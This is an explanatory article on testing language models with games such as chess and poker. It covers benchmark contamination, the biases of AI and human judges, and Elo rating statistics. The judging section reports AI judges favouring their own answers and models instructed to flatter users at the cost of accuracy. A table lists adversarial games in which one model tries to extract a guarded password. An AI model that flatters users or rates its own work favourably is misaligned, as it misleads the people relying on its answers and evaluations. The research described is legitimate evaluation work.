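# Games as Tests of AI Models

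## What does it mean to test an AI model with a game?

Game-based evaluation measures artificial intelligence (AI) models by how well they play games. Researchers have two or more models play each other many times at a game such as chess or poker, then rank them by who wins. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from vast amounts of text and respond in text. One of the main platforms is Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025 on Kaggle, its website for data-science competitions. Game Arena began with chess and had grown to ten games by November 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 models on the platform.

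### One turn of chess

A language model cannot see a board or move a piece, so developers use a harness, the software and prompts that show the model the state of the game and pass its moves back. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording of the chess harness. On each turn, the harness sends the model a short message with the current position, every move so far and the color the model is playing. The message ends with instructions to play the strongest legal move, reason step by step and give the answer in a fixed format.

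The position arrives as a line of code. Here is one from late in a game, with Black to move:

`8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54`

Each group between slashes is one row of the board, starting from Black's side. Digits give the number of empty squares, capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's. White has only a king, on the edge of the board; Black has a king, a rook and a pawn. Black can give checkmate by sliding the rook across to the edge. The model has to find this move from the text alone and write it in standard chess notation, Rh5. The software then checks the move against the rules and updates the board. This move would end the game; in most positions, the software would prompt the other model next.

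The message doesn't list the legal moves, and a model that proposes an illegal move is told only that the move was not legal and that it should try again. It gets three retries and loses the game if all three fail. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues deliberately gave so little help so that the model has to work out the legal moves for itself. They asked for the "strongest" move because a model could otherwise reasonably take the task as an invitation to a friendly game.

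When a game ends, the software records a win, a loss or a draw, and the chess ranking is based on those results. Nobody has to grade the moves or the reasoning behind them.

Researchers use the term "episode" for one complete unit of play that yields a result. An episode is a single game in chess and 100 hands against the same opponent in Game Arena's poker. The harness reveals both players' cards after every poker hand, which gives each model a chance to detect and exploit patterns in its opponent's play.

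Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Bargaining is not zero-sum. In Game Arena's version, two models negotiate over items without knowing what the items are worth to the other side, and both score if they reach a deal but get nothing if they fail. Chess is also a game of perfect information, since both players see the whole board and know every earlier move. Poker is a game of imperfect information, because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. A game can involve luck and still have perfect information, as in backgammon, where players roll dice but both see everything on the board. Half of the ten games that Plomecka and colleagues used have perfect information.

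### Answer keys and judges

Most tests of language models involve no opponent. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Such a test is cheap to run and easy to repeat, and anyone can use it to compare new models with older ones.

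Some of the tasks people give a chatbot, such as writing a cover letter, have no single correct answer. To evaluate this kind of work, evaluators use a judge, a person or an AI model that decides which of several answers is better. A prominent example is Arena, a public website (unrelated to Game Arena) where a visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and a statistical method turns the accumulated votes into ratings. When the site was called LMArena, its operators described human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and cited this as a reason to let everyone take part.

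Other projects have a strong language model judge the answers instead of the visitor. This is faster, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that both human and AI judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favor long answers.

### How a benchmark wears out

Static benchmarks often stop being useful quickly. A common cause is contamination, where test material, or close copies of it, was in a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from the public internet, where many benchmarks are published. A model can benefit from this exposure without memorizing the answers. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that sample problems can teach a model the regularities of one particular test, which raises its score without improving its general reasoning.

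Saturation is a different problem, in which scores come so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between models. It can happen even to an uncontaminated test, simply because models have become good at the task.

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, ran into both. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked by hand. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the benchmark independently, describes the procedure on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then edits the code. Automatic tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken, and the model passes only if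 every test passes.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

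About 82 of the tasks, or one in six, are flawed. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was much closer to the practical maximum than it looked. Epoch AI, which had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Some models were passing flawed tasks anyway, which was a sign of contamination. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in the project around version 4.1.

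OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to elicit benchmark material from three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 turns of conversation per task. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI compares this to students seeing the questions and solutions before an exam. They may not have memorized the material, but they will do better than students who have not seen it. The experiment shows that the models had been exposed to benchmark material, but it is harder to tell how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no figure. The company nevertheless stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

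Its suggested replacement, SWE-bench Pro, did not last long either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, since only about 70% were sound. This is possible because some of the faulty tests accepted incomplete fixes.

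Saturation also affects benchmarks outside programming. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found saturation in nearly half, with older ones worse affected. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the noise expected in that gap. The index is close to 0 when the top scores are far apart and reaches 1 when they tie. A gap half as large as the noise gives 0.78, which counts as high.

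The figure of nearly half depends on a judgment call. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22, which raises the estimated noise and makes scores more likely to count as equal. When they dropped this adjustment, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same saturation category. The index also does not distinguish between top models that are tied because they have mastered a test and those that are all stuck at a low score. The researchers call the second case stagnation, and better models may later end it. Keeping the questions secret had little visible effect on saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be conclusive.

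### Machines that played one game

People used games to test machine intelligence long before language models existed. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, called chess an ideal place to start. Its rules sharply define the permitted moves and the goal, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and most people would say that playing it well takes thinking. Shannon thought a chess machine might have no practical importance itself, but he hoped it would help solve harder problems, such as translating languages and routing telephone calls.

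Chess involves no luck once play begins, and both players can see the whole position. Every position is therefore either a forced win for one side or a draw with correct play, and a computer could in principle find out which by working backward from the end of every possible game. Shannon showed that there are far too many possible games to do this in practice. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs of moves give 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that examined a million variations per second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

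As a shortcut, he proposed that the computer look a few moves ahead and score each position it reaches with a rough formula. The formula counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with adjustments for features such as weak pawns. The computer should then choose the move that leaves it with the best score after the opponent's best reply.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, still combined search with a scoring formula, but on a much larger scale. It could examine 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Nearly everything about the machine was specific to chess. For the 1997 match, the team improved its endgame databases and hired more grandmasters as advisers. They also designed a new chess chip that could recognize features such as lines of attack, according to IEEE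 Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*.

AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, relied much more on learning. It trained first on the moves of expert human players of the board game Go and then on games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In an account Google published after the match, AlphaGo's makers said they hoped to apply the same learning methods elsewhere. But they called the victory a small step and said a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off.

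That caution was justified. Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo could have played poker or summarized a letter. Fodor uses chess and Go as examples of a recurring pattern in AI research: a machine with no general intelligence may be able to do a task that requires intelligence in a person. Winning a match was evidence of progress at that game. Where research on games helped with other problems, as Shannon had hoped, it did so because people used its methods to build other machines.

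Unlike a specialist game-playing system, a language model is trained for general use, and the same model that plays chess can also write code or translate a contract. It usually plays much worse than a specialist. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, its announcement of Game Arena, Google conceded that chess engines such as Stockfish "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". Researchers test language models on games to learn how well a general system handles a task it was not built for, and how it compares with other general systems on the same task.

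A language model that wasn't built to play a game may still have been trained on examples of it. The internet is full of chess games and poker hands, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose a common format for their poker histories partly because it had probably appeared often in models' training data. We therefore can't tell from a win alone whether a model planned well or had already learned the game in training.

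## Why would a game be a better test than questions or judges?

Supporters of games make four claims. First, the rules determine who wins, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Second, the test gets harder as the opponents get better. Third, play soon reaches positions that no answer key covers. Fourth, playing well takes several abilities at once, such as planning ahead and adapting to an opponent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues make all four claims for Game Arena. The claims are independent, and each rests on its own assumptions.

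### The rules settle the result

Two people who apply the rules of chess to the same moves will agree on who won. Google calls this a "clear, unambiguous signal of success". When it launched Game Arena, Google said that human voting solves the problems of memorization and saturation, but that votes depend on subjective preferences.

The claim holds only if the rules can identify a winner, and some contests that researchers call games have no such rules. ZeroSumEval is an open-source system for running contests between language models. Alyahya, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe the software in *ZeroSumEval*, and Khan, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) report experiments with it in a second *ZeroSumEval* paper. One of the system's seven games uses judges to decide the winner.

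| Game | What the players do | What settles the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Play ordinary chess | The rules of chess |
| Poker | Play a simple form of Texas Hold 'Em | The chips |
| Liar's Dice | Bid on dice and call each other's bluffs | The dice |
| MathQuiz | One model writes a math question, the other answers it | A target answer fixed in advance |
| PyJail | One model writes a restricted program, the other tries to extract a hidden text from it | Whether the text comes out |
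| Gandalf | One model guards a password in conversation, the other tries to get it | Whether the password comes out before the turns run out |
| Debate | Two models argue about a topic | Scores from a jury of language models |

The claim also assumes that we want to measure winning. No rule can settle which of two cover letters is better, so a game can't replace the judge there. A game avoids the need for a judge by measuring something else, and how useful that is depends partly on how unreliable judges are.

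### What sways an AI judge

One worry is that a language model will favor its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. A model may rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

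bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's author

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This bias was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. Revealing the models' names made the bias slightly smaller, so the judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as a familiar style.

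Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows which judges were right. But the rankings could be unbiased only if each model recognized the merits of its own answers better than the other models did, which seems unlikely.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks that a program can grade, so it could check whether the judges were right. On a programming benchmark, it asked 12 judges whether pieces of code met particular requirements. When code failed a requirement, OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so this ratio reflects a small number of errors.

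Self-preference mattered more on HealthBench, which grades medical chatbots on many subjective criteria. There it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. But five of the 12 judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models, when measured against the majority vote of a panel of models. On a separate test of how well models follow instructions, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

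The order of the answers can also affect a judge's choice. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The judges saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and had to pick a winner each time. A judge that picked the first summary both times contradicted itself, because the summaries had switched places. Judges contradicted themselves in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

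This test was hard because the summaries were about equally long and said nearly the same things. The judges usually favored whichever summary stood next to the article in the prompt, so they were not simply guessing. When Zarei and colleagues let the judges declare a tie and made them assess each criterion separately, disagreement between their verdicts in the two orders fell by 44% to 65%.

Some judges barely respond to the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons from 2023 that helped popularize AI judging. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split between the two positions. Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also highly consistent when it judged the same material again, so repeating the test would not have exposed this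 bias.

The evidence on whether judges prefer longer answers is contradictory. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the time, and 57% once they had forced the summaries to a set length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B served as judges in both of these last two studies, and they showed a clear preference for length in Zarei and colleagues' study but practically none in Norman and colleagues'. The preference therefore seems to depend on the task and the instructions as well as on the judge. Preferring a longer summary is also not always a mistake, since it may contain more of what the reader needs.

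### What sways a human voter

People have some of the same tendencies. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Order made no difference, with the answer labeled A winning 49.94% of the time, but presentation was associated with winning. With the model and other features of the text held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The same difference in length was associated with 8% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary with 17% higher odds.

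When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all these features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. They found no evidence from other benchmarks that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better than the original. Good answers may tend to be fuller and better written, in which case the adjustment removes some real differences in quality along with the bias.

A different set-up can nearly eliminate the preference for length. The human judges in *SocialArena* (2026) compared short role-playing answers, followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of the time.

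Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also accuse judges of sycophancy, meaning that they favor answers that flatter or agree with them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user almost no matter what. They first tested each version against a simulated user who kept pushing a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most flattering version. About 400 people then discussed policy or revised emails with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but neither of the flattering versions scored significantly better than the ordinary model.

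People who can compare several assistants tend to choose the flattering one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. However, choosing a conversation partner is not quite the same as judging an answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) is more relevant because it covers votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) and two other collections of human preferences. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Flattery may therefore distort arena rankings less than the experiments with chatbots suggest.

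Judges are biased, but the size of the biases varies greatly, and better procedures can reduce them. A game whose rules decide the result has none of these biases, though it may still favor some models through, for example, the choice of game or the wording of the harness.

### A better opponent makes a harder test

Static benchmarks saturate because their scores have a maximum. This can't happen in the same way in a round-robin, a tournament in which every model plays every other. If a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero, the two players in each game always share exactly one point. The average score is therefore always 50%, however strong the models are, and one model's score can rise only if another's falls.

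Alyahya and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that people usually evaluate models to compare them, so a ranking matters more than a raw score. That is reasonable for a customer choosing between two models, but a ranking hides progress that all models make together, since it would stay the same if every model improved by the same amount. First place also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a job. If the best model solves 30% of the tasks on a programming benchmark, the customer at least knows that it will often fail.

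The argument also assumes that the opponents improve and that the game leaves them room to improve. If two players played chess perfectly, every game from the opening position would have the same result, so the ranking could not separate them. Language models are far from perfect at chess, but players can reach perfect play much sooner in simpler games.

In ZeroSumEval's MathQuiz, opponents can raise the difficulty more directly, because one model, the "teacher", sets the test for the other, the "student". The software picks a random whole number up to 1,000, and the teacher must write a math question with that number as the answer. The teacher must then solve the question without seeing the number, to show that it is solvable. The student gets to try only if the teacher succeeds, and wins automatically if the teacher fails.

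In practice the MathQuiz questions were too easy. Khan and colleagues ran more than 7,000 games with 13 models, and the students answered wrongly in fewer than 10% of MathQuiz games. In PyJail, models wrote elaborate puzzles but could solve their own less than 2% of the time, so few valid puzzles reached the opponent. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do much better. Still, the results show that a game is a demanding test only if the opponent can set problems that are hard but solvable for the other side.

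### Positions that no answer key covers

Shannon's estimate of about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of chess moves implies some 10<sup>15</sup> ways to play the first five moves on each side. That is too many for anyone to publish a complete answer key or for a model to memorize one. Khan and colleagues add that if a model recites a memorized sequence of moves, its opponent can exploit this by departing from the sequence, because the memorized moves work only against the expected replies.

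MathQuiz also discourages relying on memory. A teacher that copies a well-known question will probably lose, because the student is likely to have seen it too.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues go further and write that the complexity of games "precludes rote memorization". That is true of whole games, but a new position may still resemble ones in the training data. Fodor's point about learning the regularities of a benchmark applies to games too. Khan and colleagues themselves think the reason models can play chess and poker is almost certainly that their training data contained so many games and so much analysis.

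In Game Arena's chess games, the models overwhelmingly chose the same opening, the Sicilian Defense, which hints at such familiarity. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues responded with a second version in which games start from 20 different popular openings. The overall ranking stayed similar, which suggests that knowledge of the Sicilian Defense had not determined it. This result doesn't rule out other shortcuts, meaning ways to win without the ability the game is supposed to test.

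### Several abilities at once

Google makes the strongest version of this claim, saying that games force models to show strategic reasoning, long-term planning and adaptation, and so provide a "robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence". Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead match different games to different abilities. They say that chess mainly tests planning and search, and that poker tests how well a player updates beliefs and handles risk. Werewolf, in which villagers try to find the werewolves hidden among them, tests deception and the ability to read others.

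These two accounts are in tension. If each game tests its own mixture of abilities, a win at one game is weak evidence of general intelligence, so an evaluator needs many games.

Both accounts also assume that a player needs the abilities in question to win. A good poker player can adapt to an opponent, but a model that never adapts may still beat weaker players. And when winning depends on several abilities, a loss doesn't show which one was missing. In the ZeroSumEval experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first place overall, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a model trained to reason at length, came last. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the games measured something that tests of reasoning miss, or whether o3-mini-high did badly because of something unrelated to its reasoning.

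A game can combine abilities without being a contest. In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) use conversational games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using it or certain related words, and the other guesses it. Players have to understand the rules, know what the word means and control their own phrasing, and the guesser also has to combine several clues. In their system, clembench, the same model plays both roles, and a program called the Game Master passes messages between them.

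Schlangen and colleagues call this a third way of testing models, alongside tests with reference answers and rankings based on users' preferences. Part of their comparison looks like this:

| | Reference answers | User preferences | Dialogue games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the task | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeatable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turns per test | One | One or more | One or more |
| Cost of testing a model | Fixed | Open-ended | Fixed |

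The comparison collects advantages that earlier work had claimed for games, so it summarizes the argument and doesn't test it. It presents games as a complement to questions and judges, whereas Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call games a "more reliable alternative" to judges.

Clembench shows how much the case for games depends on the kind of game. It scores models from 0 to 100, which makes a result meaningful without a rival but again puts a ceiling on results. In Taboo, one of its games, a stronger partner makes the task easier rather than harder. Clembench relies on new words and puzzles to keep the test fresh, and these take little effort to generate because nobody has to write reference answers. A simple new game can take as little as two to three hours to build.

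### Games the player has never seen

Researchers were trying to measure general ability through many games well before language models could play any. In 2005 the AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, held a contest with a $10,000 prize for programs that could play a wide range of games. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) describes the contest's technical basis, including a formal language for describing games. The programs were given only the rules and had to work out for themselves how to play well (Genesereth and Björnsson, *The International General Game Playing Competition*, 2013). By 2010, the organizers were advertising "previously unseen games" (AAAI, *General Game Playing Competition*, 2010).

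Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber extended the idea in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011). They proposed estimating a program's general intelligence from its results on a sample of all the games that a formal description language can express.

Unfamiliar games guard against memorization better than chess or poker do. Programmers can't build in expert knowledge of a game that the organizers haven't revealed, and the game can't be in a language model's training data. Google promises to keep adding new games to Game Arena, but the project began with chess, one of the most thoroughly documented games in the world. Familiar games, however, are easier for the public to follow and have strong engines that can check the quality of play.

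### What still needs an experiment

Some of the argument holds without any data from models. The rules of chess determine the winner, so the result doesn't depend on a judge. The average score in a zero-sum tournament stays at 50%, and chess has too many possible moves for anyone to list every position.

To find out whether a ranking reflects ability, researchers have to run enough games to separate skill from luck, and check whether the order stays the same when they change the prompt or make a small change to the rules. They also have to check whether new models keep beating old ones or start to draw with them. The claim about general intelligence needs evidence from outside the games. If planning in chess carries over to planning a software project, models that rank higher in chess should also do better on such projects than lower-ranked models that are equally good at other tasks.

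## How do wins and losses become a ranking?

The simplest way to rank models from a tournament's results is to add up each model's points. This gives the same credit for beating the weakest opponent as for beating the strongest, which is fair only if every model plays the same opponents equally often. Most rankings of language models in games therefore use a statistical method that accounts for the opponent's strength, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

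### From strengths to Elo ratings

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their method in 1952. It gives each player one positive number, a strength. A player's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together:

P(i beats j) = s<sub>i</sub> / (s<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>j</sub>)

A player with strength 3 thus beats a player with strength 1 in three games out of four, at odds of three to one. Under the formula, these odds multiply from one pair to the next. If A is a three-to-one favorite over B, and B is a two-to-one favorite over C, then A is a six-to-one favorite over C, even if A and C have never played each other. This assumption lets researchers compare two models using their games against shared opponents, but it may not hold for real players.

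Strengths can differ enormously. In Game Arena's November 2026 chess ranking, the top model's strength was about 13,000 times that of the bottom one. Researchers usually convert strengths to the more compact scale that Arpad Elo devised for human chess players:

R = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(s)

To get the chance of winning from two Elo ratings, divide the top and bottom of the first formula by s<sub>i</sub>. This gives 1 / (1 + s<sub>j</sub>/s<sub>i</sub>), and the ratio of the two strengths depends only on the gap between the ratings:

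P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>)/400</sup>)

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. In the chess tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1325 and o3 1009, a gap of 316 points. Since 316/400 is 0.79 and 10<sup>0.79</sup> is about 6.2, Gemini's odds of beating o3 were about 6.2 to one, or 86%. The top two models on the November 2026 leaderboard for all ten games, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, were 63 points apart, which gives the higher-rated model odds of only 1.4 to one, or 59%.

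In chess, these percentages are expected scores rather than chances of winning, because a draw counts as half a win and half a loss in both Game Arena papers. A model with an expected score of 59% might win 59 games out of 100 and lose the rest, or win 30, draw 58 and lose 12.

With only two models, the strengths follow directly from the results. If one scores 30 points in 40 games, the odds are three to one and the rating gap is 191 points. With more models, no set of strengths will match every pairing exactly, so the software computes the set that makes the full list of results most probable. With these strengths, each model's expected total score equals its actual total. If every pair has played the same number of games, the ranking is therefore the same as it would be from counting points. The method changes the order only when schedules differ, but it always adds an estimate of how far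 apart the models are.

### Why a rating means nothing alone

Doubling every strength leaves every chance of winning unchanged, and so does adding 100 points to every Elo rating. Researchers therefore have to choose where the scale starts. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, a rating of 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rating of 1325 means it was rated 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2, and can't be used to predict how it would do against a person with a chess rating of 1325. To estimate roughly how the models compare with human players, the researchers also matched them against the chess engine Stockfish at several skill levels. They warn that this comparison is less reliable for models outside the engine's range.

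A zero point set at the weakest model's rating moves whenever a weaker model joins. Plomecka and colleagues, who update their leaderboard as companies release new models, used a steadier reference, the average rating of 15 unchanged models. They held that average at its earlier value of 165.49 when their pool grew from 23 to 39 models. Individual ratings still changed, because new games against new opponents altered the estimates. GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6, although neither the model nor its harness had changed.

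### How much of the gap is luck?

Researchers estimate the effect of luck with a method called the bootstrap. They draw games at random from the recorded results, putting each one back after drawing it, until they have a new set as large as the original. Some games appear several times in the new set and others not at all. They recalculate the ratings from this set, then repeat the whole procedure many times. Plomecka and colleagues did this 500 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of a model's ratings is the 95% confidence interval for its rating.

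In the earlier chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's interval ran from 1217 to 1428. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in second place with 1297, had an interval from 1205 to 1405. These intervals overlap so much that the tournament did not settle which model was better, and the two swapped places when games started from a range of popular openings. o3's interval, from 928 to 1107, was entirely below both.

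A gap can also be certain but small. On the ten-game leaderboard, the interval for Gemini 4 Carbon runs from 416 to 432 and that for Gemini 4 Argon from 354 to 368. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain their order, even though Carbon's expected score against Argon is only 59%. The middle of the same leaderboard is much more crowded. Plomecka and colleagues could statistically separate 693 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs next to each other in the ranking, so a model's exact position in the middle means little.

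The width of an interval depends on both the number of games and how evenly matched the players were. One game provides information about the size of a gap in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the favorite's chance of winning. This value is 0.25 for an even game and 0.0475 for a game with a 95% favorite, so about five of the lopsided games provide as much information as one even game.

These intervals account only for luck in the recorded games, not for changes to the prompt, harness or selection of games, which can matter far more. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points on the ten-game leaderboard after an update to its harness, although its earlier interval was only about 10 points in each direction. The pool of opponents also grew, but that probably explains little of the gain, since none of the 15 unchanged models moved by more than 27 points.

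### Playing everything twice

Playing more games reduces the effect of luck but does not remove an unfair advantage. If one model always played White in chess, it would keep White's small advantage however many games it played. Other games favor one side more strongly. The player who starts Four in a Row, a version of Connect Four, can force a win with perfect play. In Dark Hex, where players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games between models.

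Game Arena therefore has the models swap places. In the first chess tournament, each pair played 40 games, 20 with each color. For games with a random element, the software can reuse the random starting conditions after the swap, so that each model plays both sides of the same situation.

The poker tournament used a similar method called duplicate poker. The software shuffled the decks for 100 hands in advance and had the two models play them. It then dealt the same 100 hands again with the seats and cards swapped. If one model got a pair of aces in the first run, its opponent got them in the second, so good cards could not favor either model overall. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, for 20,000 hands in total.

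Some luck remains because models bet differently and form different impressions of their opponents, so the two runs soon diverge even with the same cards. In the ten-game system, treating mirrored episodes as linked narrowed the uncertainty intervals by about 10% for poker and 12% for Bargaining. This helps, but a large number of games is still needed.

### When nobody is best

The Bradley–Terry model assumes transitivity: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, and so could three language models with different styles of play. Suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. If each pair plays once, every model has one win and one loss, and all three get the same rating. The tie is fair, but equal ratings imply even odds in every game, even though the winner of each game is certain.

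Now suppose that somebody enters an exact copy of B, which draws with the original. No model has become better or worse, but the points change:

| | Against A | Against B | Against the copy of B | Against C | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | – | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Copy of B | 0 | 1/2 | – | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1/3 |

A now ranks first because B, the opponent it always beats, appears twice. On the Elo scale, A leads B by about 92 points and C by about 184. The Elo formula converts the 184-point lead into a 74% chance that A will beat C, even though A always loses to C.

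Copies in the test material can also change a ranking. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 17 models and 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the models' answers and was also the top-ranked model. When the researchers added 250 copies of prompts on which it had done badly, it dropped well down the Elo ranking. The experiment used judged answers rather than games, and Liu and colleagues warn that the judge may have favored its own answers. But its verdicts were the same before and after, so the copies caused the drop whether or not those verdicts were right.

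The same paper simulates how this could influence developers. Each new model had to reach the top of the rating table, and the easiest way was to improve at whatever skill the prompts tested most often. Over time, the models became more specialized. Adding prompts chosen because they separated the existing models made the specialization worse.

Ordinary Elo ratings reflect how a model does against the average opponent on the average prompt. Liu and colleagues instead turn the evaluation itself into a game. One player chooses a prompt, trying to separate the models. The other two each choose a model, trying to get the better answer. The researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. They then rate each model by how well it would do against the other players' equilibrium choices.

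This helps in the example with A, B and C. They beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, so the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time. When a copy of B enters, the two versions share B's third. Against that mixture, A, B and C all score 50%, so they tie again. In the experiment, the same model stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after the researchers added 500 copies.

Games with three players can have many equilibria, and the usual way of choosing one is affected by duplicate options. It starts from a strategy that gives every option equal weight, so an option that appears three times gets three times the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a new measure that counts identical options as one. It guarantees full protection only against exact copies, but near-copies caused only gradual changes in their tests.

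Counting copies may also be reasonable in some cases. If many people send nearly the same request to a chatbot, that may be because the task matters to them, and a ranking that ignores repetition discards this information. An equilibrium rating can also depend heavily on a few prompts that separate the best models. It is more useful to a researcher looking for weaknesses than to a customer who wants to know how a model will do on typical requests.

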